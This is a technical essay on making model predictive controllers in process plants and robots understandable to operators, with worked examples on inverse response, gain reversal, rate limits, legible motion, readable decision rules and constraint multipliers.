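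Most industrial processes start to move in the expected direction, according to Control Engineering's *Inverse response is deceptive*, so an operator has little reason to expect an inverse response. A simple feedback controller can make the same mistake as a person. It reverses its action when the level moves the wrong way, then reverses it again when the level turns, and this cycle may continue indefinitely. The usual remedy is to tune the controller to respond slowly enough that it barely reacts to the misleading start. An MPC controller whose model includes the inverse response can keep adding water while the level falls, because it predicts the recovery. An operator who judged the action by the level's immediate direction would call it a fault.

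The drum level can also mislead an operator when steam demand drops. The pressure briefly rises and compresses the bubbles, so the level falls even though the boiler now needs less water. A controller that measures only the level wrongly adds water. The standard scheme King describes also measures the steam flow and matches the water flow to it, so it correctly cuts the water while the level is falling.

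The plant definition thus has to specify when the plant must move in the expected direction. A monotone plant always does, but a boiler drum does so only eventually, so an operator has to know roughly how long to wait before treating movement in the other direction as a warning.

### Optimisers seek the point where the direction reverses

A controller that maximises an output may steer the plant to the very point where the effect of its input changes sign. Suppose the output in steady operation is

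$$y = 4u - u^2, \qquad \frac{dy}{du} = 4 - 2u.$$

Raising $u$ increases $y$ when $u < 2$ and decreases it when $u > 2$. The optimiser chooses $u = 2$, where $y = 4$. Moving $u$ by 0.1 in either direction from there lowers $y$ to 3.99. The operator cannot tell from a reading of $y = 3.75$ alone which way to move $u$, because that value occurs at both $u = 1.5$ and $u = 2.5$.

An active constraint can preserve the operator's intuition. If equipment limits $u$ to 1.5, the optimiser stays at that limit, where the output still rises with the input at a rate of 1. Operators used to plants running at their limits may therefore have learned directions that stop holding once a new controller finds a peak between the limits.

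Disturbances move the peak, so people can't learn a fixed input at which the output stops rising and starts falling. If conditions change so that $y = 3u - u^2$, the peak shifts to $u = 1.5$. At $u = 2$, a controller still using the old model measures a drop in output from 4 to 2. If it responds by raising the input, the output falls further.

*On Bifurcations of the Zero Dynamics* (Trollberg and Jacobsen, 2015) connects such peaks with inverse response. In the paper's reactor, substance A turns into the product B, and B slowly turns into an unwanted substance C. The input is the feed flow $F$. More flow brings in more A, which makes more B, but it also dilutes the B already in the tank. These opposing effects make the concentration of B peak at 0.71 when $F = 0.375$.

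With their equations, raising the flow from 0.2 to 0.3 first lowers the concentration from 0.679 to about 0.663, because dilution acts immediately and the extra A takes time to react. The concentration then climbs to 0.704. At flows above the peak, raising the flow lowers the concentration both immediately and in the end. Because only the final direction reverses at the peak, the immediate and final directions must disagree on one side of it. This disagreement arises near peaks produced by the plant's dynamics, but not necessarily near those that come from a purely static relationship, such as a sensor curve.

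*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for a Process with Steady-State Gain Inversion* (2020) describes a controller of this kind at Dow that had run an ethylene oxide reactor since October 2018. It maximises selectivity, the extent to which ethylene becomes ethylene oxide rather than by-products. Selectivity rises and then falls steeply as the amount of chloride on the catalyst increases. The peak moves with the age of the catalyst and with reaction temperature, which the plant changes to set its production rate. The controller raised selectivity by 0.5 to 1 percent on average compared with the old scheme, and Dow had installed a second one elsewhere by July 2019.

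This was more profitable, but the plant's staff no longer had a fixed rule for whether to raise or lower the chloride. A selectivity below the peak could mean too much chloride or too little, so the designers corrected the model using occasional estimates of the best chloride level rather than using the selectivity reading directly. *Controller Design for Processes with Unmeasured Disturbances Changing the Steady-State Gain Sign* (2009) notes that a simpler type of controller, the linear controller with integral action (the part of PID that responds to accumulated error), cannot stabilise a plant whose steady-state gain may change sign.

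Testing the plant does not always show which direction improves the output, either. Extremum-seeking controllers add a small oscillation to the input and use the output's response to find the peak without a model. Trollberg and Jacobsen (2018), in *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control*, simulated one on a reactor with realistic settings and found at least five regimes in which it could remain. Several were stable, but only one was related to the optimum. The controller had misjudged the slope because of the delay between input and output, and an operator who adjusts a valve slightly and watches the response could make the same mistake.

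### The direction of the controller's own moves

The paper dryer is monotone in the relevant sense, since more steam in either section never makes the sheet wetter. Its optimising controller is harder to predict. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the uncorrected errors at the press and at the reel, and a general steam limit $c$ in place of 1 unit, the control law given earlier becomes

$$(u_1, u_2) = \begin{cases} (d_1,\; d_2 - 0.5\,d_1) & \text{if } d_2 - 0.5\,d_1 \le c, \\ (0.8\,d_1 + 0.4\,(d_2 - c),\; c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

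The table shows how much each steam flow changes when one disturbance grows by 1 point and the other stays the same.

| | Wetter at the press | Wetter at the reel |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in first section, limit not reached | +1 | 0 |
| Steam in second section, limit not reached | −0.5 | +1 |
| Steam in first section, limit reached | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Steam in second section, limit reached | 0 | 0 |

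The −0.5 is likely to surprise an operator, because the controller reduces steam in the second section when the sheet is wetter at the press. The first section adds steam to correct the moisture at the press, and this also dries the sheet at the reel, so the second section needs less steam.

When the limit takes effect, no entry changes from plus to minus, so an operator who remembers only that "wetter means more steam" in the first section is never wrong. But the first section's response to moisture at the reel changes from zero to plus, so the controller doesn't meet the strict definition, which requires each sign to stay the same. It would meet a looser definition that rules out only reversals. Even the looser definition fails in some plants, as in the refinery researchers' two-input example described earlier, where tightening one limit reversed the direction of a move.

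The entries also assume that only one disturbance changes, which may seldom happen. Suppose $d_1 = 2$, $d_2 = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, so the second section receives 0.5 units of steam. If the press alone becomes 1 point wetter, the steam falls to zero. If wetter paper arrives and raises both disturbances by 1 point, the steam rises to 1 unit. An operator who has mostly seen the second situation will have learned to associate a wet press with more steam in the second section. The signs in the table hold in both cases, so an operator's expectation can be wrong even when the control law is regular.

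### When optimal choices move one way

Economists have studied the controller's side of the criterion for decades under the name monotone comparative statics. They ask when a rise in some parameter, such as a price, must raise the best choice. For a single choice $a$ and a parameter $x$, a sufficient condition is that the benefit of choosing more grows with the parameter. If $\phi(x,a)$ is the objective being maximised, this means

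$$\phi(x', a') - \phi(x', a) \ge \phi(x, a') - \phi(x, a) \qquad \text{whenever } x' > x \text{ and } a' > a.$$

A function with this property is supermodular, and by Topkis's theorem it has a best choice of $a$ that never falls as $x$ rises. For smooth functions, the condition is that the mixed derivative $\partial^2 \phi / \partial x\, \partial a$ is never negative.

Amir and Rietzke (2025) explain in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* that when there are several choices, the parameter affects each one both directly and through the others. For the direction to be predictable, the choices must therefore also reinforce each other, meaning that increasing one never reduces the benefit of increasing another. In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) replaced both requirements with weaker ones that depend only on which option is better, and showed when these are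 necessary as well as sufficient. For a single choice, it is enough that whenever a larger choice is better at a low value of the parameter, it is also better at a high value.

The dryer fails the requirement about reinforcement. Taking $\phi$ as minus the cost gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial u_1 \partial d_1} = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial u_1 \partial d_2} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial u_2 \partial d_2} = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial u_1 \partial u_2} = -1.$$

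The last value is negative because the two steam flows can replace each other at the reel. Moisture at the press has no direct effect on the best steam flow in the second section, so the −0.5 in the table is an entirely indirect effect. At the limit, $u_1$ is the only free choice and the interaction no longer matters, which makes the direction of its response easier to guarantee. The theorem then correctly predicts that $u_1$ rises with both disturbances, including the one it responds to only at the limit.

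Reversing the sign of one input helps when there are only two. If the analyst reverses the sign of steam in the second section, the two choices reinforce each other, and by the theorem a wetter press never lowers steam in the first section or raises it in the second. With three inputs that can each replace the other two, no choice of signs makes them all reinforce each other. Reversing one makes it reinforce the other two, but those two remain substitutes. This problem is likely in plants where several heaters or valves serve the same output.

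Papers disagree about how often control problems meet the conditions, and they give examples rather than counts. In *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process*, Krishnamurthy (2022) considers problems in which each action changes the probabilities of the next state, and writes that rules such as "choose a larger action in a larger state" are useful because people can understand them, but that supermodularity does not hold in many applications. *Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes* (2017) argues that a large class of real problems satisfies the standard conditions, often because something wears out over time. Its examples include replacing machines, managing stock and controlling queues.

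These results mostly concern a single ordered state and a single ordered action, such as how worn a machine is and whether to replace it. An industrial MPC controller can have dozens of inputs and outputs, so it seems unlikely that many would pass the test as a whole. A controller that fails may still have regular directions, because the standard conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Krishnamurthy uses a weaker condition that mainly compares neighbouring actions. In one example with 201 states and three actions, the advantage of the highest action over the lowest changes sign three times as the state rises, yet the best action never decreases.

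Operators often need to compare only two situations, such as today's prices and yesterday's. Amir and Rietzke show that one well-behaved problem lying between the two, in a suitable sense, is enough for this comparison, so no guarantee is needed for every value in between. Suppose a plant's profit is $F(u) - pE(u)$, where $p$ is the electricity price and its consumption $E$ rises with every input. Compare a positive price with a negative one, at which the plant is paid to consume. The problem with a price of zero lies between them. If the inputs reinforce each other in $F$ and each problem has a single best solution, every input will be at least as high at the negative price as at the positive one, however the inputs interact in $E$. The operator can then check the direction of the change without solving any of the problems, but this check does not cover plants whose inputs replace each other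 in $F$.

### Correcting a plan by giving a direction

*Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (Barron and Zhang, 2025) uses directions but doesn't require anyone to predict them. A person looks at a plan and says how it should change, for example "faster at this point", without specifying by how much. The method then calculates which terms in the controller's objective support that change and which oppose it. It is meant for engineers working with objectives that may contain dozens or even hundreds of terms.

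Let $a$ be a list of numbers that represents the correction, with a 1 for the speed at the chosen moment, say, and zeros elsewhere. For a cost term $\ell_r$ with weight $w_r$, the consistency score is

$$\text{score}_r = \left\langle a,\; -\,w_r\, F\, \nabla \tilde{\ell}_r(u) \right\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla \tilde{\ell}_r(u)$ shows how the term changes with each planned input, including through the input's predicted effects on later states. The negative gradient is the direction in which this term alone would push the inputs. The matrix $F$ converts that push into a change in the whole plan, and the angle brackets measure how much that change agrees with the correction. The score is positive if the term supports the correction and negative if it opposes it. At an optimum without active constraints, the gradients cancel and the scores add up to zero, so the method shows how the terms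 offset one another.

An earlier method, *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), learned a robot's objective from corrections to its inputs. Barron and Zhang extended the idea to states such as position and speed, because few people can say how a robot's jerk (the rate of change of its acceleration) should differ.

They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that plans 5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. The robot was supposed to follow a curved path at 10 metres per second but slowed down because it wrongly sensed an obstacle. They asked for a higher speed 1 second into the plan. The obstacle term had the most negative score, and the term for keeping to the desired speed had the most positive. When they removed the obstacle term, the robot sped up as requested.

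Engineers commonly look for the largest cost instead, which would have misled them here. The obstacle cost was zero when the correction happened, because the robot did not come near the obstacle until almost 4 seconds later. Even over the whole plan, the speed term was about ten times as large as the obstacle term. The speed term was large because the robot had slowed down, so an engineer who blamed it would have mistaken an effect of the slowdown for its cause.

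In a second test, the robot replanned at every step while following another vehicle. That vehicle kept a constant speed, but for ten planning cycles the robot received a false prediction that the vehicle would brake. To analyse what the robot actually did, Barron and Zhang considered only each cost term's effect on the first input of each plan, since the robot discards the rest. They asked for more speed just after these cycles. Throughout the ten cycles, the scores pointed mainly to the term for keeping a safe following distance, although that term's cost stayed below 0.001.

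Barron and Zhang note that the scores would have led to similar conclusions if the other vehicle had really braked. An engineer can therefore use the method to learn that the robot slowed to keep its distance, but still has to check the prediction to find out whether slowing was a mistake.

The theoretical guarantee is also limited. Barron and Zhang prove that, for linear systems, if the weight of a supporting term increases, some plan that moves in the requested direction scores better than the old plan on the new objective. They do not prove that the new optimal plan moves that way, though they report that it did in practice, including with nonlinear systems.

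The gap arises because the optimiser readjusts all the inputs together. This matters for constraints, which Barron and Zhang treat with a similar test, checking whether a constraint is active and then whether it directly opposes the correction. Suppose an operator asks for less steam in the dryer's first section when that section has 2.4 units and the second has 1. The press term scores +0.8 and the reel term −0.8, which correctly identifies the reel as the reason for the extra steam. The steam limit scores zero because it applies only to the second section. Yet raising that limit from 1 unit to 2 would lower the first section's steam from 2.4 units to 2, as the operator wanted.

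Barron and Zhang also use corrections to choose the weights automatically. Their program solves the control problem, generates corrections wherever the result breaks a stated requirement, and finds new weights that reduce the opposition to all the corrections so far. It repeats this until no corrections remain or it reaches a set number of rounds. For the path-following robot without obstacles, it met the requirements for speed and position after 22 rounds.

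In a harder case, the predictions of the other vehicle were right for 1 second and then falsely showed it braking. After 30 rounds, the program learned to give little weight to following distance and relative speed beyond the first second, and the robot kept its following distance to within 0.15 metres. These weights suit predictions that are unreliable after 1 second, but if the other vehicle really did brake later in the plan, they would probably make the robot respond later than it should. A further correction would be needed to reveal this.

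## Can the optimisation problem be changed to make its actions easier to understand?

A designer can also change the objective or the constraints so that the controller's actions are easier to follow. Such changes usually worsen performance on the original objective, because extra restrictions can't improve the best plan available to the controller. Work on process control and optimisation has mostly measured this loss and assumed that people would understand the new actions better. Robotics researchers have tested people's reactions more directly.

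### A reference to follow, or a smaller controller

The simplest change is to have the controller track a steady state, which gives operators a set point to compare the plant with but sacrifices any profit from varying the plant's operation over time. A less restrictive option is to let practitioners specify the type of response they want. *Prescribing Closed-Loop Behavior Using Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Kheradmandi and Mhaskar, 2017) describes a controller that accepts specifications such as a smooth exponential approach that is as fast as possible, or a response that overshoots by no more than a certain percentage. The controller solves one optimisation problem to find the best response of that type that the plant can achieve while remaining stable, then a second to adjust the inputs so that the plant follows it more closely. In simulations, including one of a reactor and separator,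 the plant followed the specified behaviour much more closely than under a conventional predictive controller.

An operator who asks for the outputs to approach their setpoints smoothly can see immediately whether they do. But a simple output can require complicated inputs, so someone watching the valves may be as puzzled as before.

A large controller can also be split into several smaller ones. Forbes and colleagues recommend considering this where the parts of a plant affect each other only slightly. People can judge a small controller more easily, and they can switch it off without losing control of the rest of the plant. If a sensor drops out, fewer inputs can move unexpectedly.

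When a controller is split, its parts no longer make joint trade-offs. In the paper dryer, splitting the controller in two brings back the separate loops, which raises the sum of squared errors from 0.8 to 1. The loss could be more serious at the Burnaby refinery, where the controller cut the feed because of a pressure surge in a downstream column. A separate feed controller without the column's pressure measurement would not have made that cut.

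### Limiting how fast the inputs change

Many designers discourage abrupt moves by penalising changes to the inputs, but the weight on this penalty is hard to choose. Forbes and colleagues show a controller with one input and one output whose response changes qualitatively only when the weight changes by a factor of ten. Even after they rule out the most aggressive settings, the remaining weights range from 10 to 1,000. A hard limit on the change per step is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the valve or heater setting.

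However, a hard rate limit can conflict with stability. Suppose an input is at 5 and may change by at most 1 per step, so the controller can choose anything from 4 to 6. If only inputs near 8 would stabilise the plant after a disturbance, the controller cannot stabilise it without breaking the limit. *Robust model predictive control of nonlinear process systems* therefore first treats rate limits as soft, keeping violations as small as possible while guaranteeing stability, and then derives conditions under which the controller can guarantee hard limits too.

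Durand uses a different kind of limit, which compares each input with the action of the simple backup controller $h(x)$ that Lyapunov-based EMPC already requires. For every input and every step $j$ of the plan,

$$|u_j - h(x_j)| \le \varepsilon_r.$$

This also limits how much an input can change from one step to the next. The change consists of the distance from the old input to the old backup action, the change in the backup action, and the distance from there to the new input:

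$$|u_k - u_{k-1}| \le 2\varepsilon_r + |h(x_k) - h(x_{k-1})|.$$

The last term is small if the backup rule is smooth and the state moves only a little between measurements.

$\varepsilon_r$ sets how far the optimiser may depart from the backup rule. At zero the controller copies the rule exactly, and at a large enough value the limit has no effect. Durand proposes briefly trying several values on the plant while engineers or operators rate the resulting behaviour. The software then fits a curve to the ratings and adopts the value with the highest predicted rating. The method is meant for companies with no control expert on site to tune the controller.

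### Why stability survives any choice of the limit

The ratings people use to adjust this controller cannot destabilise the plant, even though they are subjective and may be wrong. The backup controller's action is at a distance of zero from itself, so it satisfies the new limit for every $\varepsilon_r \ge 0$. It also satisfies the Lyapunov constraints described earlier, provided the disturbances and the sampling period are small enough. The optimisation problem therefore has at least one solution, whatever value of $\varepsilon_r$ people choose.

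Stability follows from the Lyapunov constraints alone, which every solution must satisfy and which do not contain $\varepsilon_r$. People can therefore change $\varepsilon_r$ from one sampling instant to the next while they try out settings. Durand notes that the intended limit on input changes may not hold during this trial, but that the stability guarantee still does. In the example above, if the backup controller calls for 8 and $\varepsilon_r$ is 1, the controller can choose anything from 7 to 9. The input jumps by at least 2, so the design allows less smooth inputs when stability requires them.

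The same constraint also lets anyone who can calculate the backup rule's action predict the controller's action to within $\varepsilon_r$, a use Durand does not discuss. This prediction error has a guaranteed maximum, whereas the surrogates described earlier usually come with an average error, which can hide large mistakes in rare situations. The bound is useful only if people can understand the backup rule. In Durand's simulations of another reactor, the rule for the heat input is a formula involving derivatives of the Lyapunov function, which few operators could use. A simple proportional rule would be more helpful, if one could stabilise the plant over a large enough region.

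### Eight runs of an ethylene oxide reactor

Durand illustrated the rating procedure on the simulated ethylene oxide reactor introduced earlier. The measure of success was the yield, the ethylene oxide leaving the reactor as a share of the ethylene fed to it. Each run started from the same state and lasted ten operating periods, with five decisions per period. The runs differed only in $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed between consecutive decisions in either the feed flow or its ethylene concentration.

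| Largest change per step ($\varepsilon$) | Yield | Shortfall from the unrestricted yield | Invented rating, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.17% | 25% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 7.93% | 17% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 8.23% | 14% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 8.37% | 13% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8.44% | 12% | 7 |
| 1 | 9.03% | 6% | 2 |
| 3 | 9.61% | 0% | 1 |
| No limit | 9.61% | 0% | none |

Durand fitted the curve

$$\text{rating} = 68.9\, e^{-3.84\,\varepsilon}\, \varepsilon^{0.848} + 0.793,$$

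which peaks at $\varepsilon = 0.848/3.84 \approx 0.22$. A further run with this limit gave a yield of 8.33%, about 13% below the unrestricted yield.

Durand made up the ratings for these runs to demonstrate the procedure and chose them so that a simple curve would fit. The example also left out the Lyapunov constraints and limited the input changes directly, without reference to a backup controller. It therefore shows how yield depends on the rate limit in one simulated reactor, but it doesn't test the stability argument or measure people's opinions.

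The method applies the same limit to both inputs, although their ranges differ. In the simulation's scaled units, the flow can range from about 0.07 to 0.70 and the concentration from about 0.25 to 2.46. A limit of 3 is larger than either range, so it gives the same yield as no limit. A limit of 1 restricts only the concentration. The selected limit of 0.22 lets the flow cross about a third of its range in one step, but the concentration only a tenth. A separate limit for each input might achieve the same smoothness with less loss of yield.

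### Are smoother actions easier to understand?

Even real ratings would not have shown that operators understood the controller. Durand describes the ratings as judgments of how well a run balances profit against wear on the valves and other actuators. An engineer could rate a run highly because the valves move gently, without knowing why they move. Durand presents the method as a way for users to adjust the response until they find it interpretable. However, Durand acknowledges that changing a constraint may not make the behaviour look interpretable until the plant is close to a steady state, where much of the benefit of EMPC may be gone.

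Smooth actions can be puzzling. In the second Burnaby incident, the controller lowered a temperature target gradually, and engineers still had to investigate why. Sudden actions can be easy to understand, as when a safety system closes a feed valve after an alarm.

A rate limit can even make an action harder to understand, by separating it in time from its cause. Suppose a heater must supply 6 more units of heat when a new load arrives. Without a rate limit, the controller can raise the heat when the load arrives, and an operator can see why. If the heat can change by only 2 units per step, the controller has to start two steps earlier, and with a limit of 1 unit, five steps earlier. A tighter limit therefore makes the explanation depend more on a forecast, which the operator may not have seen.

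A better test would be to ask operators to predict what the controller will do next, or to judge whether a particular move is a fault, and compare their accuracy under different limits. If a limit raised satisfaction but left accuracy unchanged, it would have made the controller more acceptable without making it more interpretable.

### Penalising surprise

Robotics researchers have tried to add people's expectations to the objective. They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Planning researchers use a closely related term, explicable, for behaviour that fits the observer's expectations of the robot. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the lowest-cost path, such as the shortest, as the most predictable.

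By that definition, an ordinary MPC plan is already as predictable as possible to someone who knows the cost, the model and the limits and can do the calculation. Operators usually can't, so a useful penalty for surprise needs a model of what operators really expect. In the paper dryer, for example, an operator used to single loops expects 2 units of steam in the first section, while the controller applies 2.4. A designer could add a penalty for departing from that expectation and minimise

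$$(2-u_1)^2 + (2-0.5\,u_1)^2 + (u_1-2)^2.$$

The controller then applies about 2.22 units. The penalty cuts the surprise by almost half and raises the sum of the squared moisture errors only from 0.80 to 0.84, because small departures from an optimum add little error. But the operator still sees that the press is drier than its target and does not know why.

### Motion that reveals an intention

Legible motion is meant to show observers part of the reason for a robot's actions. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the robot's goal can infer it quickly from the movement. If two objects are close together, a straight path towards one is predictable but ambiguous. A path that curves away from the other object early on is longer but more legible.

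Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, built this idea into an MPC controller. They assume that someone who has seen part of the robot's path believes it is pursuing goal $g^*$ with probability

$$P(g^* \mid \text{path}) = \frac{e^{-C(\text{path},\,g^*)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g} e^{-C(\text{path},\,g)/\lambda}}.$$

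Here $C(\text{path}, g)$ is the cost of reaching goal $g$ given that path, and $\lambda$ measures how inattentive the person is. The controller receives a reward for raising this probability, with more weight on the early steps of the plan.

Suppose the straight path has a cost of 1 for either of two goals, so the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. A curved path has a cost of 1.2 for the true goal and 2.2 for the other. With $\lambda = 1$, the curved path raises the probability of the true goal to 0.73. If the controller minimises path cost minus $a$ times this probability, it chooses the curve when $a$ exceeds about 0.87. For a distracted observer with $\lambda = 5$, the same curve raises the probability only to 0.55, so the robot would have to exaggerate its path more to reach 0.73.

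Goyal and colleagues tested five versions of the controller with 45 people, who repeatedly walked past a robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. One version had no reward for legibility. Another emphasised the robot's destination, the far end of the hallway. The other three emphasised the side on which the robot would pass, and two of these adapted to the person's movement.

The two adaptive versions averaged about 5.7 on a 9-point scale for competence, compared with 5.1 for the version without legibility and 4.6 for the one that emphasised the destination. People also walked more smoothly with all three passing-side versions than without legibility. A legible robot therefore has to reveal something the person needs to know, which in a hallway is how the robot will get past them, since they can already guess where it is going.

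This is only indirect evidence that people understood the robot better. When participants rated whether they could quickly and accurately tell where it wanted to go, their answers did not differ significantly between versions. The question may have been poor, since the destination was obvious throughout. The adaptive versions also did more than signal. One chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and people may have liked it for getting out of their way. The version that signalled a fixed side received the same average competence rating as the one without legibility.

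In a second study with 45 people, legible motion also helped distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this. Ratings were more favourable in earlier experiments described in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), where people who worked with a robot arm preferred legible plans to predictable ones and found the collaboration more fluent. But legibility and predictability can conflict. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that exaggerated motion may reveal the goal sooner while looking less like what people expect, and that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people by replanning abruptly.

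Legible motion can also help people notice a mistake. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that guesses which object its user wants and helps to reach it. With ordinary assistance, the user may not discover a wrong guess until the arm has moved well away from the right object. The paper's controller favours actions that would be much more likely if the user wanted the guessed object than if the user wanted any other. A user who sees the arm heading clearly for the wrong object can correct it early. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, the controller improved users' understanding of the robot's guess and reduced the effort they put into controlling the arm. This approach comes close to the stricter standard of interpretability described earlier, under which people must be able to tell when an action is bad.

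In a process plant, the equivalent of the passing side might be the limit the controller is trying to protect. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a form of legibility in which behaviour only has to narrow the possible goals to a few, which might be enough to tell an operator where to look. But moving a valve just to signal the limit would disturb production. Robots signal through motion partly because a separate display needs extra hardware and divides the user's attention. Control-room operators already watch screens, so showing them the limit there would usually be cheaper.

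### Optimising a rule that people can read

Goerigk and Hartisch restrict the solver to rules that people can read, whereas the earlier restrictions leave people to interpret the solver's output. The rule determines the decisions, so it describes them exactly, though restricting the solver this way may worsen performance. A surrogate such as Mitrai's decision tree imitates a finished controller and may differ from it, so its explanation can mislead.

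The method searches for the short decision tree, and the solution at each of its leaves, that together give the lowest total cost over a set of past or anticipated situations. In one example, a company must select two of five projects in each of ten situations with different costs. The best tree tests whether project 2 costs more than 5.5 and whether project 3 costs more than 6. If neither project exceeds its threshold, the company selects both. If only one does, it selects the other and project 5. If both do, it selects projects 1 and 5. The total cost over the ten situations is 63, compared with 53 if the company optimised each time and 93 if it always chose the best fixed pair.

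Goerigk and Hartisch conclude that interpretability reduces performance by only a few percentage points. That figure comes from finding routes through artificial grids and compares the tree with a free choice among the same few routes, so it leaves out the loss from having so few routes to choose from. They also tested the method on Chicago traffic data, with 100 pairs of start and end points, and measured how much of the possible improvement over one fixed route each rule achieved. On new data, rules with two routes achieved 12.1% and rules with four achieved 17.6%, so full optimisation would have gained several times as much.

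The rules that people would find most natural did worst. A tree that used only the day and the time achieved 1.8% with two routes and 2.7% with four. The better rules often used the traffic speed on one road, frequently one along the shore of Lake Michigan, probably because traffic there indicates conditions across the city. A driver could easily follow such a rule without understanding what that road has to do with the journey.

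Goerigk and Hartisch did not test the rules on decision makers, and they studied separate decisions rather than feedback control. Choosing among four fixed actions would be crude for most plants, but a tree could instead choose among four simple control laws. The designer would then have to prove stability for the whole set of laws, including switches between them.

### Measuring the price of interpretability

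The same result can look cheap or expensive depending on the comparison. The selected limit in Durand's reactor lowers the yield by 13%, but part of that yield was available without EMPC. At the steady state that Durand lists, which uses ethylene at the same rate, the yield is about 6.4%. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that the restriction gives up:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{restricted}}}{J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{simple}}} = \frac{9.61 - 8.33}{9.61 - 6.4} \approx 40\%.$$

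Here $J$ is the yield under free optimisation, under the restriction or under the simple alternative. The runs started with extra ethylene oxide in the reactor, which added perhaps 0.2 points to every yield, but correcting for this changes the share only slightly. In the project example, the readable rule costs 19% more than full optimisation and gives up 25% of the possible saving. In Chicago, the rules gave up 82% to 88% of the possible saving.

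A plant can also use this share to work out when the restriction is worthwhile. Suppose operators switch off the unrestricted controller part of the time because they don't understand it, and the plant then runs at its steady state. If they never switch off the restricted controller, it produces more on average when the unrestricted one is off more than 40% of the time. If they switch off both equally often, the restriction only reduces yield. The decision therefore depends on how operators behave, which the reactor simulation doesn't model.

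The whole loss should also not be attributed to interpretability. The unrestricted yield of 9.61% ignores wear on the actuators, and a company that knew the cost of this wear could include it in the objective. The controller would then move the actuators more gently for purely economic reasons, and only any further loss would come from making it easier to understand. That further loss should be compared with the effort of explaining the controller's actions without changing it, which would not reduce the yield.

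## Can a single action be explained from the optimisation itself?

A solver that computes an MPC action also produces much of the information needed to explain it: the plant's predicted path, the active constraints and their multipliers. If these are not enough, an engineer can change one element of the problem and solve it again.

### What a multiplier measures

In the paper dryer, the controller applies 2.4 units of steam in the first section, although 2 units would put the press exactly on target. To find the multiplier of the 1-unit limit on the second section, add the limit to the cost with an unknown price $\mu$:

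$$L = (2-u_1)^2 + (3 - 0.5\,u_1 - u_2)^2 + \mu\,(u_2 - 1).$$

At the optimum, a very small change in either steam flow leaves $L$ unchanged. For $u_2$, this condition gives

$$\mu = 2\,(3 - 0.5\,u_1 - u_2) = 2 \times 0.8 = 1.6.$$

The multiplier is twice the error that remains at the reel. More steam in the second section would be valuable because the paper there is still too wet.

A multiplier is a slope, so it is accurate only for small changes in the limit. If the limit is $c$ instead of 1, the lowest possible cost is $0.8\,(2-c)^2$ for any $c$ up to 2. The multiplier falls to 0.8 at $c = 1.5$ and to zero at $c = 2$. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 therefore saves 0.8, not the 1.6 estimated from the multiplier at $c = 1$.

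The multiplier also doesn't show how the limit affects the first section, but re-solving the problem with a higher limit does. With the limit raised to 2, the first section returns to 2 units and both errors vanish, so the limit accounts for the extra 0.4 units.

Looking only for the largest multiplier is a poor way to find this reason. Multipliers measure effects on the total cost, so a limit in an unrelated part of the plant could have a multiplier of 10 without affecting the dryer. Their size also depends on the units. If the plant measured steam in thousandths of the present unit, the multiplier on steam would be 0.0016.

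Real controllers have many multipliers. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, split each one into contributions from individual inputs. Their method applies to the linear programme that sets steady-state targets in many refinery controllers. At its solution, the number of inputs that are still free to move normally equals the number of outputs held at a limit. If the matrix $G$ contains the effects of those inputs on those outputs, and $c$ the costs of moving the inputs, the multipliers are

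$$\lambda^\top = c^\top G^{-1}.$$

Each multiplier is therefore a sum with one term for each free input. In an example with two inputs, relaxing the upper limit on the first output lowers the cost by 56.2 per unit. The resulting change in the first input lowers the cost by 81.4 per unit, while the change in the second raises it by 25.1. The method pairs this output with the first input, which does most to hold it at its limit.

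Siang and O'Connor applied the method to 200 days of minute-by-minute data from a controller with 30 inputs and 63 outputs. The three most common states of each input covered more than 99% of the record. An engineer can use a rare pairing to decide where to look. For example, the steam to a distillation column normally controls the purity of the product. If the method pairs it with the pressure drop across the column instead, the column may be flooding. Siang and O'Connor acknowledge that there is no agreed way to check whether the pairings are right. A change in costs can also alter a pairing while the controller's targets stay the same.

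### When multipliers mislead

Soft limits can make an action harder to explain from the optimisation. If the designer enforces a limit through a penalty in the cost function, the solver has no multiplier to report for it. If the designer instead adds a variable that measures the violation, the solver reports a multiplier, but once the plan exceeds the limit, this multiplier equals the marginal penalty the designer chose.

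Two limits can also restrict the same thing. Suppose the valve and the steam supply each allow at most 1 unit in the dryer's second section. Any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 1.6 satisfy the conditions for an optimum, so one solver's multipliers may point to the valve and another's to the supply. If only one limit is raised before re-solving, the other still holds and the first section still receives 2.4 units. An engineer who raised each limit separately would conclude that neither mattered, and would have to raise both to find the reason. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) avoids this problem by searching over sets of constraints.

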